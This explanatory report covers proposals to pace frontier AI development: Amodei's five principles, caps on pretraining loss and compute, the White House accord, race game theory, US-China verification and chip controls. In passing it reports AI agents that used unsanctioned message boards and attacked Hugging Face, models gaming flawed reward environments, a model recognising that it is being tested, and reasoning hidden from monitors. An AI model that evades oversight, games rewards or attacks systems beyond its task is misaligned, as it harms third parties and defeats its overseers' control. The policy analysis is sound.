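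SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all the original signatories worked at companies building frontier models, so they were asking for a way to slow their own work. Dean Ball, who signed the letter and had earlier helped to draft Trump's AI Action Plan, said that he and most of the signatories he knows want only a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). For example, if automated research made progress ten times faster, halving that speed would still leave it five times faster than now.

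The request is sensible because inspection methods and agreements take years to develop, and a government that waited for an emergency would have neither. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out domestic rules. It defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of ability gets developed, in a country or internationally, and suggests that the United States might begin at home and seek international agreement afterwards.

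### Testing bodies and off switches

Hassabis's standards body would test models with frontier-level benchmark scores before the public could use them, and limit access to any it judged too dangerous.

But a test before release comes too late for some of the main dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Internal models can also be much more capable than public ones. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index of general ability, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

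California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers, before training a large model, to have a way to halt the training and shut down every copy they controlled. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law based on models' size and cost could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

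An off switch does not slow AI down until somebody uses it, so it is one of the least burdensome forms of restraint. But it helps only after somebody notices a problem, and OpenAI took about ten days to work out what its agents had done in July. A developer also cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

### Amodei's three steps

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because dictatorships would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he had changed his mind for two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had shown what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar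 group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

The first step is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same continuing access as employees. They would report incidents, check that the company follows its safety practices, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Bank supervisors already work inside some banks in this way. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and in October it agreed to assessments by METR.

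The second proposal is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help with some of this, because agreements between competitors can break competition law. The third is for democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, limited to what they can verify.

Embedded evaluators make the other steps more credible, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a laboratory is keeping a promise to slow down. But a laboratory that invites evaluators in can revoke their access if they cause trouble, and the September plan gave them no power to stop anything. Puel calls Anthropic's commitments modest but considers them the first that any laboratory made without waiting for others.

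### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for federal legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
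- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Above set levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

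These rules would go much further than Hassabis's, because they cover models that are never released. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points.

Under the outline, lawmakers would have to decide how much safer a model must be to match a given gain in ability, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. Amodei assumes that careful work can make the risks very small, and he rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He also considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate and thinks the company pushes others to race by staying in the lead.

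### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable, although its safety and security staff may use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone.

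Researchers keep using the previous model during a waiting period, which limits the delay to progress. Suppose the new model would make research twice as fast as unaided work, and the previous one makes it 1.8 times as fast. A company that waits 60 days then loses a tenth of the progress it would have made in that time.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. But a waiting period would also let evaluators look for dangerous behaviour before a new model starts to shape its successor.

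Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is a real setback for Anthropic, but it slows the whole frontier only if rivals don't use the time to overtake.

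### Why counting operations misses capable models

Most laws that single out frontier models do so by counting training operations, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' ability to better algorithms, and he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

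Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25. That would help for a while, but if efficiency rises sixfold a year, then in about 15 months a model that now takes 10^26 operations will take fewer than 10^25.

The disclosure is also bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring large clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that unmonitored computers may already be enough to train dangerous models, or may soon be. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26.

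### Could a limit on prediction error work?

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Pretraining loss is a model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often convert it into "perplexity", for which lower is also better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

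Loss has advantages as a measure. It sums up broad ability in one number, and a laboratory can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards, as OpenAI's own models show:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index of ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
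| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was far more capable.

A company could also make its loss look worse without making its product worse, since customers never see the figure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never wrote the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

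Kaplan's other objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a flaw in how one awards points can make a model misbehave. In the company's automated safety audits, its larger models misbehaved less than its smaller ones. The misbehaviour score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four audited, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also best at recognising that it was being tested.

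OpenAI worries more about pretraining, because models with a lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down where people can check it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects better pretraining to also improve the models that do the monitoring. Nobody yet has good evidence about which danger is greater, so limiting only one kind of training would be risky.

Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would do more good than harm, as long as a competent third party enforced it. They would also limit algorithm research to keep unused improvements from building up.

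### What could be measured instead?

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, including tests of whether they can evade monitors. But test results depend on how much compute the tester is willing to use. Tillman (2026) explains in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when they get far more compute for a task than they had in training. A test that uses little compute could therefore badly underestimate them.

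Regulators could also measure what happens inside AI labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, considers the first two at least as important as the usual measures of performance. These two bear more directly on the danger of runaway self-improvement than any count of operations does.

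How a company divides its compute is probably the easiest thing to turn into a limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly publish independently audited figures and use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable. In their example, a company that now uses 64% for this would move most of it to serving customers and to safety research. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI self-improvement by about a year.

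A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If the company has 100 units of compute, the cap cuts its capabilities research from 64 units to 15. If its stock of chips triples every year, 15% of its compute will equal 64 units after about 16 months. The cap therefore only delays research unless regulators keep lowering the percentage.

If capabilities research were restricted, companies would have a strong incentive to relabel it. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities research and ignoring work that uses little compute. This rule would sometimes penalise harmless projects, but it would be harder to cheat than one that required judging every project's purpose exactly.

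### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 has four layers: safety controls inside each company, internal monitoring of those controls, independent audits, and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord is voluntary but "morally binding" and leaves room for legislation later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, and that officials were considering whether to make the framework binding.

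The accord could catch some problems. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face, and a good auditor might have discovered this. But the auditor could not have made OpenAI stop, and if the company kept the findings private, other laboratories could not have learned from them.

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is best understood as a scheme for managing safety. It would become useful for controlling the pace of development if Congress gave its auditors legal powers and told them what to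 look for.

| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training, for at least six months | Ability beyond GPT-4's | Outside experts | Companies, or governments if they refuse |
| Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Any work towards it before it is safe | Not stated | Not stated |
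| MIRI's draft treaty | Training and some research | 10^24 operations, or a banned research topic | International inspectors and member governments | Member governments |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training without a means of shutdown | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Outside auditors | The state's attorney general |
| Pacing letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | None | The tools it requests would make checks possible | Not stated |
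| Hassabis's standards body | Release | Benchmark scores | The standards body | The body, under federal oversight |
| Amodei's five principles | Training, internal use and release | Capability levels, or completion of a much stronger model | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Federal government |
| Pachocki's loss limits | Training | An agreed pretraining loss | Not stated | Companies |
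| Larsen and Dean's cap | Compute for capabilities research | More than 15% of the total | Independent auditors | Companies or governments |
| White House accord | Nothing about pace | None | Internal and independent auditors | Companies' own boards |

### What would people do with the extra time?

Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from.

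He is right about that kind of research. AISI could replay its July incident with different instructions and different models only because it had models that attacked people. More time would allow much more of this work. METR's investigators, for example, had only six days at OpenAI, and with a year they might have found out how training produced the behaviour.

But much useful work in 2023 did not need better models. Governments could have begun to track chips, train inspectors and write rules for outside evaluators, and laboratories could have secured their model weights. If they had, the signatories of the pacing letter might not have had to ask for a way to slow AI development three years later.

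Security is the clearest use of extra time, because people can count the results. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. Altman described a broader use when he said on a podcast that slower development would give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", as Axios reports.

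Larsen and Dean think the year their cap would gain is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to negotiate a lasting agreement such as MIRI's treaty. This answers Amodei's question well, because governments can negotiate while researchers work on alignment, and the agreement would still be useful if the research failed.

Another problem with a fixed period is that it ends whether or not anyone has made progress. Pachocki's proposal would instead require laboratories to reach a milestone before continuing. The limit might last indefinitely if the milestone proved impossible, and a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to declare success early. Anthropic will face this temptation in January, when it decides for itself whether it has made enough progress to start training its next model.

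## Could a slowdown hold among rival companies and countries?

Anthropic's decision in January will be harder if OpenAI and Google have kept training in the meantime. A company that slows down alone can lose customers and investors to its rivals, and a country can lose its lead. Whether a joint slowdown would last depends on what each side could gain by breaking it and how dangerous each side thinks the race is.

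### A game with two players

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, can each race or go slowly. If one gets ahead, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. If they stay level, each gains 5. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a 10% chance of happening if both race, 8% if only one races and 2% if both go slowly.

Each laboratory's payoff is its gain minus the expected cost of a catastrophe. A lone racer, for example, gets 10 − 8 = 2.

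| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3 each | A gets −8, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets −8 | −5 each |

Each laboratory does best by matching the other. If B races, A loses less by racing too. If B slows down, A gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. Economists call this an assurance game, because each player would gladly slow down if it could be sure the other would too. With these numbers, a laboratory should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same.

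Now divide the chances of catastrophe by ten, to 1%, 0.8% and 0.2%:

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 4.8 each | A gets −0.8, B gets 9.2 |
| **A races** | A gets 9.2, B gets −0.8 | 4 each |

Each laboratory now does best by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because a laboratory that is certain its rival will go slowly has even more reason to race. The slowdown would hold only if somebody could punish cheating.

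If the original chances of catastrophe are tripled instead, going slowly is best whatever the other laboratory does. Small differences in the assumed risk can therefore change which game the laboratories are playing. If all three chances fall in proportion, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe with both racing drops below about 8.3%.

The size of the prize also matters. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins". If getting ahead is worth 14 and staying level is worth 7 to each laboratory, then even at the original, higher risks a lone racer gets 6 and two slow laboratories get 5 each, so racing is the best choice.

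For a slowdown to hold, both players also have to believe in the danger. If A puts the risk at 10% and B puts it at 1%, B will race whatever A does, and A will expect this and race too. An American president who calls the risks a hoax therefore makes it harder to agree on a slowdown, whether or not he is right.

Axios described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If their leaders mean what they have said about the danger, their position is probably closer to an assurance game, which is much easier to solve.

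### How a lead affects safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in more detail in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level.

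The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by *d*. Count a team's own safe success as 1 and a disaster as 0. If the leader chooses safety level *s* and wins, the other team gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also about what it would then get. It holds back as long as

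*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, that chance rises to 70%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make the race more dangerous, and that the danger tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Inspectors who check a slowdown should therefore report whether each side is keeping to the limits, while revealing as little as possible about how good its models are.

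### Why companies hesitate to cooperate

The employees who signed the pacing letter said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Governments are under pressure too, because a slowdown that scared investors could hurt millions of voters. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

The companies might also profit from slowing down together. In a commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Li Yuhua argues that they could sell their existing models for longer and put off the huge cost of the next ones, while Elon Musk's xAI would have time to catch up. These incentives would help a joint slowdown hold, but they would also make it look like a cartel.

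American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to limit output is one of the clearest violations. Customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses. A safety motive may be no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, despite its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

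Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies from cooperating on safety, even where a court might have allowed it. Some kinds of cooperation are much riskier than others:

| Form of cooperation | Example | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 | Low |
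| Sharing reports of incidents and safety methods | Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share some information in 2025 | Low, unless they also share prices or product plans |
| Pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold | None yet among the leading laboratories | High, because it limits output |

(The examples come from Felstead, but the ratings are a rough judgement.)

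Until 2024, companies could consult joint guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on when competitors may work together. Felstead wants new guidance and legal protection for safety work, modelled on existing laws about information sharing and joint research. Under one such law, companies that register a joint research venture with the government are liable only for actual losses if they lose an antitrust case.

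David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, rejects any exemption. Li reports his argument that if OpenAI and Anthropic really think their unreleased models are dangerous, they can slow down on their own. This is partly fair. Anthropic has delayed its next model without anyone's permission, and in Armstrong's model a leader can always give up some of its lead for safety. But a laboratory that is barely ahead has little lead to give up.

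A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. American courts also generally protect companies' right to lobby together for such a law. But an American law would not bind laboratories in China.

### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

Trump thinks a slowdown would let China catch up quickly. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument in September. Whether they are right depends on how long the slowdown lasts and whether China joins it.

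The best Chinese open models are about three months behind the best public American ones. If American laboratories stopped for 60 days and Chinese ones carried on, the Americans would still be about a month ahead. If the Americans ran at half speed for a year, they would lose six months of progress and end up about three months behind.

These calculations probably overstate what China would gain. Copying a method is easier than inventing it, so Chinese laboratories might slow down as they ran out of American work to learn from. American laboratories also have stronger models they have not released. The argument is still a good one against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but it is weak against waiting periods of a few weeks and does not apply to a slowdown that China also keeps to.

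A lead is also worth less if the danger is high. In the first game, losing to China lowers the payoff by 10, but a catastrophe lowers it by 100, whoever causes it.

### What China has said about pacing

Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's September essay. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he had paired his call for a slowdown with a request that Washington stop selling powerful chips to China and crack down on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", according to TechRadar.

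Chinese commentators have mostly agreed with him. The experts in Qi's article, which appeared in the state-run Global Times, said that Americans who want to slow down and those who don't are both trying to contain China. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing new models.

Li compares the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in ancient China at which the host's advisers planned to murder the guest. He argues that if China accepted a joint slowdown, American tests and monitoring of chips could become the template for international rules and keep China behind. If China refused, it would be accused of neglecting safety.

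Some prominent researchers reject a slowdown outright. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount," according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology.

Chinese laboratories are behaving much as Gao would want. In *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, Chang (2026) reported in June that they were building very large models despite American restrictions. Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which limited one danger without slowing the company down.

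President Xi Jinping has been more open to some limits on AI than Trump. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI must always be under human control, while Trump wrote online that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

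Xi can easily talk about human control because he has not said what China would give up for it. But his statements weaken the argument that China would never discuss limits, and Washington has not tested those statements by offering a slowdown of its own.

### The incident hotline

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's visit in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but is otherwise almost the same as the Chinese version, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

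The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese hospitals' computer systems, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning with technical details could stop it from retaliating.

But neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. A government can also warn its rival only about incidents it knows of, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own incident in July.

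The talks are also meant to let the two sides compare how they test models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They include no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

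Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before an emergency arises. In a hopeful precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. But they had already been negotiating over tests for years, whereas talks on the pace of AI have not begun.

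### How could anyone check?

In the assurance game, each side needs to be fairly sure that the other is going slowly. Inspectors could miss minor breaches, but they would have to catch a serious one before the cheating side gained much from it, so that the other side could respond in time.

Chips are the easiest thing to count. A handful of companies make the most advanced ones, so governments could record each chip as it left the factory and check later that it was where its owner said. These records and checks would show roughly how much training a country could do, but would miss smuggled chips and any that a government made secretly at home.

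Counting chips also gets less useful every year. By the earlier estimate of an H100's speed, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do 10^26 operations in about 290 days. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a year later 1,700 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and after two years fewer than 300 could. The original cluster would draw about 14 megawatts with its cooling, which is hard to hide, but the smallest would draw about 0.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary office building.

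Inspectors could also visit data centres to find out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. A developer would have to show that each record came from a training run it had declared, and inspectors could repeat small parts of that run to check.

Reinforcement learning is harder to tell from ordinary service to customers, because in both cases the chips spend much of their time generating answers. Inspectors might also spy, and neither country would want the other's officials near its best weights. The two countries would therefore probably need equipment that could confirm that a limit was being kept without revealing anything else.

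Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could see much more. They could read internal test results and notice that researchers had found a much better algorithm, but only at the company that had let them in. It is hard to imagine Beijing admitting American evaluators to Moonshot, or Washington admitting Chinese ones to Anthropic, so each country might need its own evaluators and some way to check their reports.

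| Check | Problem when algorithms improve | Problem when weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | A secret project needs fewer chips each year | Somebody with few chips can start from a strong model |
| Inspecting data centres | Dangerous training can move to sites too small to inspect | Any site can train a downloaded model further |
| Embedded evaluators | They can see new methods but can't stop staff from taking them elsewhere | They can't see what other people do with the model |

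A treaty could reduce the problem of public weights by counting the computation that went into the original model as well as any further training. If the limit were 10^26 operations, anyone who downloaded a model that had already taken that many would exceed it by training the model further. But thousands of people might have the file, and inspectors couldn't visit them all. A country that wanted a verifiable slowdown would therefore have good reason to stop publishing its strongest weights as a first step.

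Li reports that Amodei compared a speed limit for AI to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads and kept increasing their arsenals. A treaty that limited only chips would similarly leave laboratories free to make AI more capable by improving their algorithms.

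### Do chip controls delay Chinese laboratories?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Companies need a licence to export chips above a certain performance level. The most advanced chip China can buy under such a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier.

Until recently, a Chinese laboratory could legally avoid US chip controls by renting better chips abroad. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne. To comply, data centre owners will presumably have to know who is actually using their chips, which may be difficult if a laboratory rents through another company.

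Some evidence suggests that the controls hurt Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Chinese government also complains that the controls constrain its companies, according to The Business Times. Both want the controls lifted, but their complaints are plausible because training and experiments take a lot of compute.

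There is also evidence that the controls have had limited effect. After four years of controls, Moonshot could still train Kimi K3 to within about three months of the frontier. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to their efforts to build their own chips. He thinks those chips are many years behind. If they are closer than he thinks, the controls may have helped create a competitor to Nvidia.

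Neither side can show what would have happened without the controls. With unlimited chips, Chinese laboratories might be level with American ones by now, or ahead. The controls have plausibly delayed China's best models by months and had a larger effect on how many copies of those models Chinese companies can run. The November restrictions will give better evidence. If they work, the gap between Moonshot's models and the frontier should widen during 2027.

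### Can controls and cooperation go together?

Amodei wants both tighter chip controls and an agreement with China. Armstrong's model partly supports this plan, because a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But the controls may also increase enmity. If they raised the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay suggests the problem is real. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip rules to test the improved relations between the countries.

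Bessent thinks competition will not affect the agreement on military decisions. He is probably right about agreements that don't weaken either side's position. The two countries can warn each other about runaway agents and keep humans in charge of weapons while they compete as hard as before. The United States and the Soviet Union reached similar agreements during the Cold War.

A slowdown is different because it would preserve the American lead. The first game can be changed to reflect this, so that the United States gains 7 and China gains 3 when both move at the same speed. If both go slowly, China gets 3 − 2 = 1. If China races alone and gets ahead, it gets 10 − 8 = 2. Racing is then best for China whatever the United States does, and tighter controls would make the division of gains more unequal.

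The United States could offer China something in return for going slowly. If the offer were worth 2 points, China would get 3 and the United States would still get 3, instead of the −3 it gets when both race. Compute is an obvious thing to offer, since China needs it to run existing models in its hospitals and factories.

A slowdown agreement would be easier to enforce with rented chips than with exported ones. An H200 is hard to take back once it is in China, but the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can record what its customers do and cut them off if they break the agreement. The US government could let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad only if they accept inspection. It would have to make this offer before China's own chips were good enough that those companies had no reason to accept.

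Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved after Shenzhen. The Trump administration has so far treated the controls as a way to stay ahead and has not offered to loosen them in exchange for a slowdown.
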